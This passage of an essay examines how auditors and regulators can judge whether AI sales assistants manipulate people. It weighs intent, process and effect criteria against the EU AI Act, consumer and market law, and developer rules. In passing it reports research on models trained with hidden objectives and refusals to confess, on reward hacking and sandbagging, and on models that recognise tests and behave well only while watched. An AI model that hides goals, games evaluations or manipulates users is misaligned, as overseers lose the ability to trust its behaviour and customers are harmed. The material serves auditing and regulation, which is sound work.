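Suppose an auditor starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the fund assistant follows the commission. She moves the commission to Fund A, and the recommendation moves too. Assume that this happens 90% of the time with an assistant that follows the commission, and 10% of the time with one that doesn't, since replies vary. The chance that this assistant follows the commission is now

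(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26,

or about 69%. That seems enough to demand the firm's records, though not enough to punish anyone. The same result with another pair of funds would raise the figure to about 95% if the two tests were independent. They might not be. If editing the prompt makes the assistant pay more attention to whichever fund the auditor has just edited, both tests will mislead her in the same way.

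Courts have one advantage over this auditor. Jurors know roughly how people go about getting what they want, so they can reject an implausible innocent explanation for why the nephew bought poison, but nobody is that familiar with language models.

### Saved transcripts and free querying

"Only the system's outputs" covers two different situations. In one, the auditor has 10,000 saved conversations in which the assistant always recommended Fund B, and Fund B paid the commission throughout. An assistant that follows the commission would have produced these conversations, but so would one that always recommends Fund B because it copied an old brochure. Another 10,000 conversations under the same commission would not help the auditor tell them apart, because the two assistants would behave differently only if another fund paid the commission.

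That situation sometimes arises on its own. If Fund A began to pay the commission in March, the auditor can compare February with April. But the funds' returns or the customers may also have changed in March.

An auditor who can query the system freely can create the situation she needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* calls this access prospective, meaning that she can inspect what the system would do as well as what it has done. It also notes that the method works whatever is inside the system. However, it goes too far in describing the results as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that such recognition may be more common than the company believes.

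Casper and colleagues also object that an auditor who can only query a system cannot study its components separately. For example, the fund assistant might write "we earn a commission on this fund", and a separate filter might delete the sentence before the customer sees it. To an outside auditor, the model would appear to have concealed the commission. An auditor who could examine each component would find that the model disclosed it and that somebody at the firm installed the filter, so she should ask about that person's intent rather than the model's.

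Developers worry that outsiders with full access will leak the model. Casper and colleagues suggest giving auditors "de facto white-box" access, which would let them run any analysis they like on a model without being able to copy its weights. They also note that Google, lobbying the EU on the AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. They call this claim unsubstantiated.

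### Searching for planted behaviours

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal or habit, and auditors who do not know what it is try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites two such games from 2025. In one, run by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting its reward. In the other, by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Four teams is a small sample, but the success of three of them is hard to reconcile with the claim that there is never any evidence of a system's goals.

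Games with human teams are hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer cannot play again. *AuditBench* uses an AI investigator instead. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of instilling the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess to it. Several of the behaviours resemble manipulation, such as flattering everybody or trying to make users emotionally attached to the model. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

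The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary chat. It reliably found flattery and encouragement of attachment, because these appear in everyday replies even when the model denies them. The best additional tool raised the overall rate to 58.0%. This tool used a second model to write many openings, which the audited model then continued as plain text outside the usual chat format.

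The tools that examined the models' internals did worse than the best black-box tools. Averaged over five such tools, success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but on those that resisted confession most strongly it was three or four points lower than with chat alone. Part of the problem was that the investigator struggled to interpret what the tools found. In a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool found internal features related to the input and output formats of programming problems. This was a good clue, but the investigator could not use it and went on asking general questions about puzzles and code.

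This does not refute Casper and colleagues, because they write about what access makes possible, while *AuditBench* measures what one fairly small model achieved with current tools. The investigator also never saw the training data. Half of the models had learned their behaviour from 3,000 sample conversations showing it, and an auditor who could read a few dozen of those would probably not have needed ten guesses.

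Some models praised the work of Anthropic's researchers without reservation and gave everyone else normal feedback, a behaviour especially relevant to sales assistants that pick their targets. Chat rarely revealed this, and none of the internal tools helped. Having the model write the *user's* side of many conversations did help, because it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which showed the investigator where to look. The investigator then succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor might use the same method to find which customers an assistant presses hardest. But a firm's live product seldom allows it, so the "black-box" tools in this study still require more access than a customer has.

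The success rates are also weaker evidence about intent than they appear. The investigator had to describe a behaviour, such as steering conversations towards emotional connection, but did not have to show that the model was doing this *in order to* make the user attached. Because the researchers planted each behaviour by narrow training, it may have been easier to find than one that emerged gradually from training on sales.

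### Auditors with partial access

Auditors of leading AI systems often have a kind of access that is neither free querying alone nor everything Casper and colleagues ask for. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to do catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' wishes. The reviewers, who work at METR, relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they judged the company's account of the evidence and gathered none of their own. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change.

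Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Auditors can thus sometimes reach a useful verdict without determining what a system intends. The fund assistant could do little damage, whatever its aims, if it could only recommend funds from a short list of cheap, sensible ones.

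The access METR receives has varied a good deal. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had an unredacted version of Anthropic's report, written answers to questions and interviews with staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that a METR team has begun to receive employee-like access, to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Developers therefore partly decide whether an outside auditor has only outputs, and they can change that decision.

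More access doesn't always bring certainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very unsure what to make of it. The pace of research can be at least partly measured. If people with inside access find it hard to agree on that, they are unlikely to find it easier to agree on a model's aims. Readers of the published assessment are in a worse position, since they have to take METR's word for what the redacted evidence showed.

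Better methods might matter as much as better access. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but these provide too little evidence because it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on the tests.

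### Why behaviour fits many goals

The premise that outputs fit many goals is true, and it stays true even if the auditor knows everything the system would ever do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, analyse behaviour as the product of two hidden things. A *reward function* *R* scores each action in each situation. A *planner* *p* turns a reward function into behaviour, and it includes whatever biases and weaknesses the agent has. Let π be the agent's policy, meaning what it does in every situation. Then a planner and a reward function fit the behaviour if

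*p*(*R*) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy π and every reward function, there is a planner that produces π when given that reward function. Their one-line proof uses a planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given.

They also construct three simple pairs that fit any policy. Suppose the fund assistant always recommends whichever fund pays the commission.

| Planner | Reward for recommending the fund that pays | Reward for recommending the other fund | What the assistant does |
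|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: acts the same whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Recommends the fund that pays |
| Greedy: picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Recommends the fund that pays |
| Anti-greedy: picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Recommends the fund that pays |

With the indifferent planner, the assistant has no goal. With the greedy planner, its goal is to sell the fund that pays a commission. With the anti-greedy planner, its goal is to avoid selling that fund, but it always acts against its goal. Moving the commission to another fund cannot show which explanation is right, because the recommendation follows the commission in all three. If the auditor could assume that the assistant was rational, watching it in more situations would narrow down its possible rewards. When the planner is also unknown, watching it in more situations may not narrow them down.

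Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations helps less than one would expect in ruling out the anti-greedy explanation, which may seem absurdly complicated. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and turning the greedy explanation into the anti-greedy one only requires reversing two signs. The indifferent explanation is close to the simplest possible, because any pair that fits has to reproduce the behaviour and the indifferent explanation contains little else. The explanation that people would find most sensible, with some real wants and some real weaknesses, is probably longer than any of these. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because a program's length depends on the language in which it is written.

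Armstrong and Mindermann studied machines that learn what humans want, but the three pairs do not depend on the agent being human. They conclude that inferring what an agent wants from its behaviour requires assumptions about its planner or its rewards, and that observation cannot supply those assumptions. People share many such assumptions about each other, which is why jurors can agree about the nephew. Ward and colleagues also assumed that a system always chooses its best policy, which rules out the anti-greedy planner.

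Records of how a developer trained a system can offer some support for such an assumption. An assistant trained at length on sales is likely to be good at selling, so it would be strange if it were trying not to sell. But the records do not establish its goal. The CoinRun agent's training rewarded it for collecting coins, and it still ran past the coin to the end of the level.

### Does the influence follow a payoff?

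The auditor of the fund assistant may not need to choose between the three explanations. They all fit the same policy, so the assistant would behave the same way under each of them. Whether its recommendations follow the commission is a question about its behaviour, so the answer doesn't depend on which explanation is correct.

Suppose the auditor writes 200 customer profiles. The assistant recommends Fund B to 170 of them (85%) when Fund B carries the commission, and to 60 (30%) when Fund A carries it and nothing else changes. Moving the commission therefore changes the recommendation rate by 55 percentage points. A regulator can act on that figure without knowing what, if anything, the assistant intends.

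She can also examine how the assistant responds when its methods fail. Carroll and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues' definition of agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. They suggest that a system's influence looks planned if the system adapts in order to keep it. Posing as a customer, the auditor might say that talk of regret doesn't persuade her because her brother sells insurance and uses the same line. An assistant that only copies sales talk might repeat the line or drop it. If it regularly praises her shrewdness instead, then brings up the deadline, and stops pressing her only when she chooses Fund B, it is behaving as though it aims to make the sale by whatever method works.

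This reply to the emptiness argument has limits. The auditor has to think of the payoff in advance. If she varies only the commission, she will not notice that the assistant favours funds that invest in the model's developer. Showing that the assistant's replies follow a payoff is also not enough to show manipulation, since a shop's assistant may say openly that it lists its partners' products first. And the auditor sees only a sample of replies to the profiles she wrote, never the whole policy.

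A critic could add that Noggle and Renzo define manipulation by the wish to have someone respond badly to reasons, and that a 55-point difference does not show that the assistant has this wish. That is correct, but an auditor who wants to know whether a firm should change its assistant mainly needs to know what drives the recommendations. If she wants to blame someone, the candidates are usually people, and she can look for evidence of their intentions in the usual way.

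### Process and effect under the same test

Process and effect criteria should be held to the same standard of evidence, and neither meets it as well as critics of intent tend to assume. An auditor who applies a process criterion can often look up facts that a transcript leaves out, such as the real deadline, but she will have more trouble finding out what the customer noticed. Carroll and colleagues discuss asking people whether they were aware of a system's influence, but people can be mistaken about how a system works, and the question may prompt them to say yes.

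Even with all the facts, an auditor needs norms. She has to decide how much regret a missed investment deserves, or which of a fund's drawbacks an honest adviser must mention. Reasonable people disagree about both, and more access would not settle the disagreements. If these questions have no correct answer, a process criterion is empty in some cases because there is no fact to find, which is a worse defect than a lack of evidence. The defect does not affect every case, since nobody thinks that a false deadline is a good reason to hurry.

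Effect criteria are the hardest to apply if the auditor has only outputs. A saved conversation usually ends before the customer buys anything, and it never shows what she would have done without the assistant. Letting the auditor query the system freely does not help, because an auditor posing as a customer has no real purchase decision for the assistant to influence. The auditor needs access to users, but Carroll and colleagues observe that owners of recommender systems rarely allow such research on deployed systems because the findings might damage their reputations.

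She could recruit her own participants, but that would be expensive. In the invented figures used earlier to compare baselines, 60% of customers chose Fund B with the firm's assistant and 58% with a neutral one. She would need about 9,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gap at the usual 5% significance level. By contrast, a few dozen replies to each version of the prompt would be enough to detect a 55-point difference in what the assistant recommends. Even a large experiment would give her only a wide range for the number of buyers the assistant had swayed.

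A standard based on harm to the customer's interests requires the same kind of inference about hidden goals as one based on the assistant's intent. Armstrong and Mindermann briefly propose their own definition, under which a system manipulates someone if it pushes her into situations where her behaviour serves her own rewards very badly. Applying this definition to a customer who bought Fund B requires knowing what she wants. Her purchase does not settle that, because she may want high returns and have chosen well, or want safety and have chosen badly. Her goals are easier to infer than the assistant's, since an auditor can ask her and can assume that she thinks more or less as other people do.

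| Standard | Saved transcripts | What free querying adds | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent: the influence follows a payoff | Little, unless the payoff changed | Whether the advice changes with the customer's needs and, if the auditor can edit the prompt, with the commission | Payoffs nobody thought to vary |
| Intent: the system wants her to reason badly | Almost nothing | Weak hints | A way to identify the system's wants |
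| Process | Cues and one-sided wording | Whether drawbacks go unmentioned only when they would hurt sales | Facts about the fund and the customer, and agreed norms |
| Effect | An occasional complaint | Almost nothing | Purchases, and a baseline |
| Selection | Almost nothing | How common the pressure is now | Earlier versions and the reward |

### The version that survives

The argument holds for an auditor who can only read saved transcripts, unless the commission happened to change during the period they cover. Even the modest standard of whether the influence changes with a payoff is close to empty for her, in the sense that she has no evidence with which to apply it.

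The argument also holds, for now, against definitions that require the system itself to want its target to be moved by bad reasons. Auditors cannot infer such a want from behaviour without making assumptions about how the system makes decisions, and tools for examining a model's internals are not yet reliable enough to supply the missing evidence. The problem may only be a lack of evidence, in which case better tools could eventually help.

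The argument fails for an auditor who can edit the system prompt and collect enough replies, because she can find out whether the recommendations follow the commission. It partly holds for an auditor who can query only the live product. She can learn whether the assistant ignores the customer's needs, but she would need the firm's instructions to know whether an assistant that ignores them is following a commission or repeating a brochure.

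The argument is therefore a better reason to widen auditors' access than to remove intent from the standard. Under an effect standard, auditors would not have to look for aims, but the regulator would have to get them customers' purchase records and a neutral assistant for comparison.

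## Criteria used in law and in AI developers' own rules

The EU's ban on manipulative AI was first drafted around intent, but the final version also covers effect. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have banned systems that use subliminal techniques "in order to materially distort a person's behaviour". Tegan Cohen criticised that draft as too narrow in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The European Parliament then proposed amendments that widened the ban, as described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The final version, Article 5(1)(a), adds manipulative and deceptive techniques. It also applies to techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so a company can break the law without meaning to distort anyone's choices.

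The ban is still narrow, because a case has to meet every one of its conditions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) list four:

1. *Supply or use.* Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. *Technique.* The system deploys subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
3. *Distortion.* The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide as they otherwise would not have done.
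4. *Harm.* The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A plausible causal link must also connect the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The provision therefore combines criteria about process (the technique and the impaired decision) with criteria about effects (the changed decision and the harm). Intent matters mainly as one of two ways to meet the third condition. The Commission wrote the guidelines to help national authorities enforce the ban. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the ban authoritatively.

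The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 without changing this provision. The amending regulation (on EUR-Lex) adds bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans take effect on 2 December 2026, according to *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026).

Under the new bans, a company that supplies such a system breaks the law if the system is intended to generate the material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Someone who uses the system breaks the law only if they use it for the purpose of generating the material. Article 5(1)(a) applies the same wording to the developer of the fund assistant and to the investment firm. If it worked like the new bans, the developer could break the law by failing to include adequate safeguards against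 foreseeable manipulation, while the firm would break it only if it aimed to manipulate.

### What "purposefully" still requires

The word "purposefully" seems to restore the intent requirement that "or the effect" removed. The two can be reconciled if "purposefully" applies to the technique and "or the effect" to the distortion it causes. For example, a firm might put a countdown timer on its website to hurry visitors without wanting anyone to make a bad decision. But on this reading the ban would miss a system that had learned to use countdown timers by itself.

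The European Commission avoids that result by reading "purposefully manipulative" techniques as ones that are designed to undermine people's free choices or that "objectively aim" to. It states that the ban covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". A system may learn manipulative techniques because its training data contain many examples (the Commission cites Carroll and colleagues on this) or because manipulation wins good ratings from the people who provide feedback. The Commission also accepts that the system itself may pursue the objective of distorting behaviour, because the AI Act's definition of an AI system includes implicit objectives. The ban does not require anyone to intend harm either, as the Act's *Recital 29* confirms.

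These two examples match the *imitation* and *sales training* origins of the fund message. The Commission's reading is therefore broader than the selection criterion, which excludes copied sales talk when read narrowly.

However, the Commission makes an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", provided that the company has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. It does not explain when behaviour is incidental. A misleading sentence that appears once in 10,000 replies presumably qualifies, but one that appears in every tenth reply because copywriters often used it presumably does not, since otherwise the example about training data would make no sense. Frequency alone cannot determine whether behaviour is incidental, because a system might manipulate only the 2% of users who reward it for doing so.

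In 2023, Franklin and colleagues proposed a behavioural definition of intent that would have separated systematic manipulation from chance more clearly, without evidence of anyone's state of mind. But authorities would have had to test how a system's behaviour changes with the circumstances. The Commission's wording instead lets them start with the technique a system uses.

The exception also means that if two companies sold identical assistants, one after careful testing and the other after none, only the careless company's assistant would count as using a purposefully manipulative technique. This is a reasonable way to decide which company to fine, though it is strange as a definition of manipulation.

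For *deceptive* techniques, the Commission does not require a purpose. Presenting false or misleading information can be enough if it has the effect of deceiving people. A model that hallucinates, stating something false that its developers did not intend, "may not" count as deceptive, particularly if the company has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health, education and elections. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary overstates this allowance by implying that a warning to users is enough.

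One of the Commission's examples of deception fits the provision poorly. In it, a system learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, behaves well until the evaluation ends and then resumes its bad behaviour. The system deceives its testers, but the harm falls on users, who may not have been deceived. To apply the ban, an authority would have to argue that the testers' distorted decision to approve the system led to the harm. The provision covers harm to "another person", but the causal chain is long.

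### Proving distortion and harm

The European Commission accepts that the causal requirement can be met before the effects have fully materialised. An authority needs a sufficient indication that they are likely, based on the circumstances, existing scientific knowledge and information about how the system affects people in real life. It does not have to prove that a particular customer would otherwise have bought Fund A, which even a large experiment could rarely establish.

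The Commission's example is a well-being chatbot that encourages users to exercise excessively without rest or water. If the company could reasonably expect some users to follow the advice and be seriously harmed, and it took no suitable precautions, the ban applies even though the company wanted to make people healthier.

This flexibility could lead to weak inferences. An authority might find false urgency in a transcript, cite research on false urgency and conclude that the message probably distorted customers' decisions. Google DeepMind's experiments give reason to doubt that inference, because the rate of manipulative cues did not consistently predict what people believed or did.

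Companies are not responsible for distortion caused by outside factors they could neither foresee nor control, such as a user becoming depressed because of events in her own life. The Commission adds that a system's opacity may affect the conclusion about causation, but doesn't say whether it would count for or against the company. If it counted in the company's favour, companies would benefit legally from building systems that nobody can explain.

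The harm must also be significant. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and tells authorities to consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Minor injuries such as bruises usually do not qualify. The Commission's example of financial harm is a chatbot that offers fraudulent products and causes significant losses, which is far more harmful than most sales talk.

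Small losses spread over many people are harder to classify. If the fund assistant persuades 100,000 customers to choose a fund that costs each of them €40 a year more than an equally good alternative, they lose €4 million a year in total. The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, but it writes that the effects on individuals should always be "material and significant", so the ban would probably not apply. It might apply if the assistant persuaded a few hundred people close to retirement to put their savings into a fund that could lose half its value.

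One reason the Commission gives for reading the ban narrowly is that a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the AI Act, common and legitimate commercial practices, for example in advertising, are also not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law.

Authorities have had little time to test any of this, because the ban has applied only since February 2025 and the rules for enforcing it only since August 2026. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) notes that most of the member states consulted saw no need to change the list of banned practices, partly because nobody had experience of applying it. The Commission concluded that the list already covers the most harmful AI-driven dark patterns and addictive designs. It said only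 that companion apps "may" fall under the ban if they manipulate people harmfully.

### Criticisms of the earlier drafts

Some well-known objections to the ban concern wording that no longer exists. Cohen addressed the Commission's first draft, which covered only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of certain vulnerable groups, and only physical or psychological harm. She argued that manipulative AI is dangerous mainly because it can find and use each person's weak points, and that hidden images have little to do with this danger. She also pointed out a practical problem with banning subliminal messages. They come to light when the manipulator confesses or somebody notices them, and a noticed message is arguably no longer subliminal.

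The final text addresses much of this criticism. It adds manipulative and deceptive techniques, and the recital includes financial harm and harm that accumulates over time. But Cohen's doubts about causation still apply, because it is hard to trace a person's decision back through a system whose workings nobody fully understands. Her point about collective harm also still applies, since a system that discourages thousands of people from voting may damage an election without significantly harming any one of them.

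Her criticism of the separate ban on exploiting vulnerable groups, now Article 5(1)(b), also still partly applies. That ban covers people vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. The European Commission says loneliness does not qualify, because anyone can be lonely. To act against an app for exploiting lonely adults, an authority would have to use Article 5(1)(a) and show that the app appreciably impaired those adults' ability to make an informed decision. It would not have to show this for the listed groups.

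Franklin and colleagues were responding to a later draft, which the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. It already contained both "purposefully manipulative" and "the effect". They objected that the draft mentioned "personality traits" without defining them. The final article dropped the term, so that objection no longer applies.

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation may miss systems that change what people like now and so change what they do much later. For instance, a year of cheerful messages about risk could leave a customer eager for risky investments, which she then buys from a different firm. The European Commission does mention effects on people's opinions and beliefs, but the ban still requires distorted behaviour, and by the time there is any, the cause may be hard to find.

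The Commission's guidelines match only some of the definitions that Franklin and colleagues proposed. Franklin and colleagues recommended defining subliminal techniques broadly, to cover cases where a person is unaware of the attempt to influence her, how it works or its effects on her. The guidelines use almost the same definition. For deception, Franklin and colleagues wanted to require an intentional act, but under the guidelines a deceptive effect is enough. They also proposed that a decision must be free of manipulation to count as informed. This would have made the law circular, because authorities are supposed to identify manipulation partly by asking whether a decision was informed.

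### The average consumer and the personalised message

Most sales messages that fall short of the AI Act's threshold still come under consumer law, which has long required no proof of intent. The test in the EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is whether a practice is likely to make the average consumer take a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have taken. According to the European Commission, an authority does not have to prove that any consumer's behaviour changed. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement on deception similarly covers practices likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably, on a point that matters to the choice.

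The average consumer is a legal standard, not a statistical average, and is assumed to be reasonably well informed, observant and careful. Authorities judge how such a consumer would typically react. They do not have to show that a certain percentage of real people were misled, though the Commission encourages them to use behavioural research. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair the average consumer's decisions.

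A standard like this makes the fund message fairly easy to assess. The directive lists practices that are always unfair, including falsely stating that an offer will be available only for a very limited time in order to get an immediate decision. If the offer does not close on Friday, the authority needs no evidence of the message's effects. If the deadline is real, the hidden commission becomes the main issue. Under the directive, failing to identify the commercial intent of a practice can be a misleading omission if the context does not make that intent clear. A customer who takes the assistant for a neutral adviser therefore has a good complaint, and a stronger one than a customer who knows it is trying to sell her something.

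Under consumer law, the authority thus does not have to find incriminating emails or run an experiment. However, it can rely on an official's judgement about a hypothetical consumer instead of evidence about real ones, so it may penalise a message that an experiment would have shown to be harmless. A cautious firm might also stop mentioning real deadlines, which would hurt the customers in the *advice* case. The requirement that the practice be likely to affect a purchase reduces these risks but does not remove them.

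The test works less well for personalised messages because it was designed for advertisements that show many people the same message. Suppose 50 of an assistant's 1,000 customers are very anxious about retirement. The assistant learns to stress the deadline only to those 50, which raises the share of them who buy Fund B by 40 percentage points, a gain of 20 sales. Across all 1,000 customers, the share rises by only two points, and a calm, careful reader shown one of the messages might find nothing wrong with it.

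Cohen points out that standards such as the average consumer are meant to leave out individual quirks, whereas a manipulative AI system can work by finding and exploiting them. She also acknowledges that judging each case by the individual's own weaknesses could make a firm liable because a customer happened to be tired or distracted for reasons unrelated to the firm.

Under the European Commission's reading of the AI Act, authorities should normally consider the average member of the group that a system targets, but they may consider specific individuals when the manipulation is highly personalised. A sensible version of this approach would define the group by the traits that the system responds to. If an AI assistant pressures only anxious customers, for example, authorities would consider how its message affects a typical anxious customer. The firm would then be responsible for a weakness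 that its system used, but not for one that played no part in the message. It would be difficult to find out which traits the system uses, since a firm is unlikely to have a list.

### Honest trades and manipulative ones

The US and Europe have chosen differently between intent and effect in regulating market manipulation. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that "manipulative", in the main American law against securities fraud, refers to intentional or wilful conduct designed to deceive or defraud investors. American law also bans spoofing in futures markets, which it defines as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before anyone can accept it.

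Honest traders routinely cancel orders because prices move or they change their minds. A single cancelled order looks the same whether the trader lost interest in buying or only wanted others to think demand was rising. Without an intent requirement, a regulator might punish ordinary trading.

Prosecutors can still prove intent, and the evidence they used in one case is encouraging for auditors of AI. Michael Coscia, the first person convicted under the spoofing ban, used a program that placed small orders on one side of the market and large ones on the other. The programmer testified about what Coscia had asked him to build. Trading records also showed that about 36% of Coscia's small orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange were filled, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. A trader who wanted both kinds filled would be unlikely to produce that pattern. The case differs from an audit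 of an AI system, though, because the records helped to establish a person's aim and a witness could say what that person wanted.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation and the UK's version of it can apply even when no one intended to manipulate the market. They cover trades, orders and other behaviour that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that keep a price at an artificial level. In *Winterflood* (2010), decided under an earlier UK law, the Court of Appeal rejected the argument that the regulator had to prove a purpose of distorting the market. The EU also requires member states to make market manipulation a crime, but this requirement covers only serious cases where someone acted intentionally.

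The difference matters for trading software that learns by trial and error. Suppose a program learns to profit by placing large orders and quickly cancelling them, and nobody at the firm notices. The European rules can apply to the misleading orders themselves, but an American spoofing case would need somebody who intended to cancel them. The American approach is therefore likely to miss manipulation that a machine has learned by itself, while the European approach is more likely to catch an honest large order that happens to move the price.

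The European regulation reduces that risk by allowing a trader, in some cases, to escape liability if he proves that he had legitimate reasons for the trade and followed an accepted market practice. Under a similar rule for the fund assistant, the authority would have to show only that the message was likely to mislead customers. The firm, which has the instructions and the training records, would then have to give an innocent explanation.

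### What developers ask of their models

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 to guide its Claude models relies mainly on a process criterion. Under this criterion, Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. It may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. For example, Claude may warn a customer that they could regret waiting if the delay would lose them money, but not if they would lose nothing.

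The constitution adds a disclosure test. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Like the accounts of manipulation that focus on hidden intentions, this test would catch the politician with the insincere environmental arguments but miss open nagging. The constitution also forbids Claude to manipulate users against their interests, for example through false urgency, even when the deployer asks it to.

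OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says the assistant must never steer the user in pursuit of an agenda of its own. The rule depends on whose aim the influence serves. Steering includes psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis. The rule addresses the possibility, raised by the *Value Leakage* experiments, that a model's own leanings shape its advice.

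The rule alone would not cover the *commission* case, where the agenda belongs to the investment firm. Another Model Spec rule is more relevant there, under which the assistant should not, by default, mislead users by stating falsehoods or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. An undisclosed commission could well be such information.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework contains a different type of rule. The framework sets out when a model's abilities become dangerous enough to need special precautions, and in September 2025 the company added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if someone could use it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm.

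This is an effect criterion applied to what a model *could* do. A model might reach the threshold without ever having manipulated anyone, because a propagandist could use it very effectively. The threshold would exclude a model that badgers every customer but persuades none of them. It is suitable for deciding how closely to guard a powerful model, but it doesn't help a customer decide whether the fund assistant treated her fairly.

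Developers of the most capable AI models can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who follow it must assess four systemic risks, including harmful manipulation, which the Code describes as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. The description mentions persuasion and personalised targeting as well as deception, with particular emphasis on long conversations and on influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

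The code thus counts very effective persuasion as part of the risk, although Article 5 does not ban lawful persuasion. The difference makes sense because the code requires developers to assess and reduce a danger, whereas Article 5 bans a practice and punishes those who engage in it. A developer could take precautions against a highly persuasive model without anyone deciding whether each of its arguments is manipulative.

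### Rules for a model and tests for an auditor

The disclosure test is useful to whoever is doing the influencing, if they know their own motives. For example, a salesman can ask himself whether he would mind the customer knowing about his commission. The test is less useful to an auditor, because she cannot observe whether a model is "comfortable". She can ask it, but its answer is just another output, and the model may have learned in training what a good answer sounds like.

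The rule works if training a model on the constitution makes it less likely to press customers who have no reason to hurry, even if no one can check each reply against the rule. Some measures that suit an auditor would make poor instructions. If a developer told the assistant to keep its average effect on sales of Fund B below two percentage points, the assistant could comply while pressing the 50 anxious customers hard. An instruction never to mention deadlines would also be easy to check, but it would stop the assistant from warning a customer who really was about to lose money.

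An auditor can sometimes turn a rule for the model into an experiment. To adapt the disclosure test, she could tell a random half of the customers about the commission before they choose a fund. In the invented figures below, a third group learns about a commission on an unrelated insurance product, because any mention of commissions may make people suspicious.

| What customers learn before choosing | Share choosing Fund B |
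|---|---|
| Nothing about commissions | 60% |
| The firm earns a commission on an unrelated product | 57% |
| The firm earns a commission on Fund B | 45% |

The 12-point gap between the last two groups suggests that many sales depended on customers not knowing about this commission. It does not show that the model had anything to hide, because the experiment measures customers' reactions rather than the model's attitude. Customers might reject a good fund merely because the firm profits from it.

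OpenAI's rule against a private agenda is easier to adapt, at least for agendas that an auditor can guess. As with the commission, she could keep two products the same and change only which of them benefits OpenAI. If the model consistently favored the product that benefits OpenAI, that would be evidence that it breaks the rule. Publishing rules also lets outsiders hold the company to them. If a developer promises customers that its model will not steer them and tests show that it does, a consumer authority can treat the promise itself as misleading.

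The table applies Anthropic's disclosure test and Article 5(1)(a) to the fund message to show how a rule for the model differs from a legal test. The legal column is based on the assumption that buying Fund B would be likely to cause the customer significant harm, except in the *advice* case, where the fund suits her.

| Origin | If the assistant applies the disclosure test | If an authority applies Article 5(1)(a) |
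|---|---|---|
| Commission | Fails, since it would have to reveal that it favours Fund B for the sake of a commission the firm wants to hide | Likely to apply, because the firm's aim or the effect on the customer is enough |
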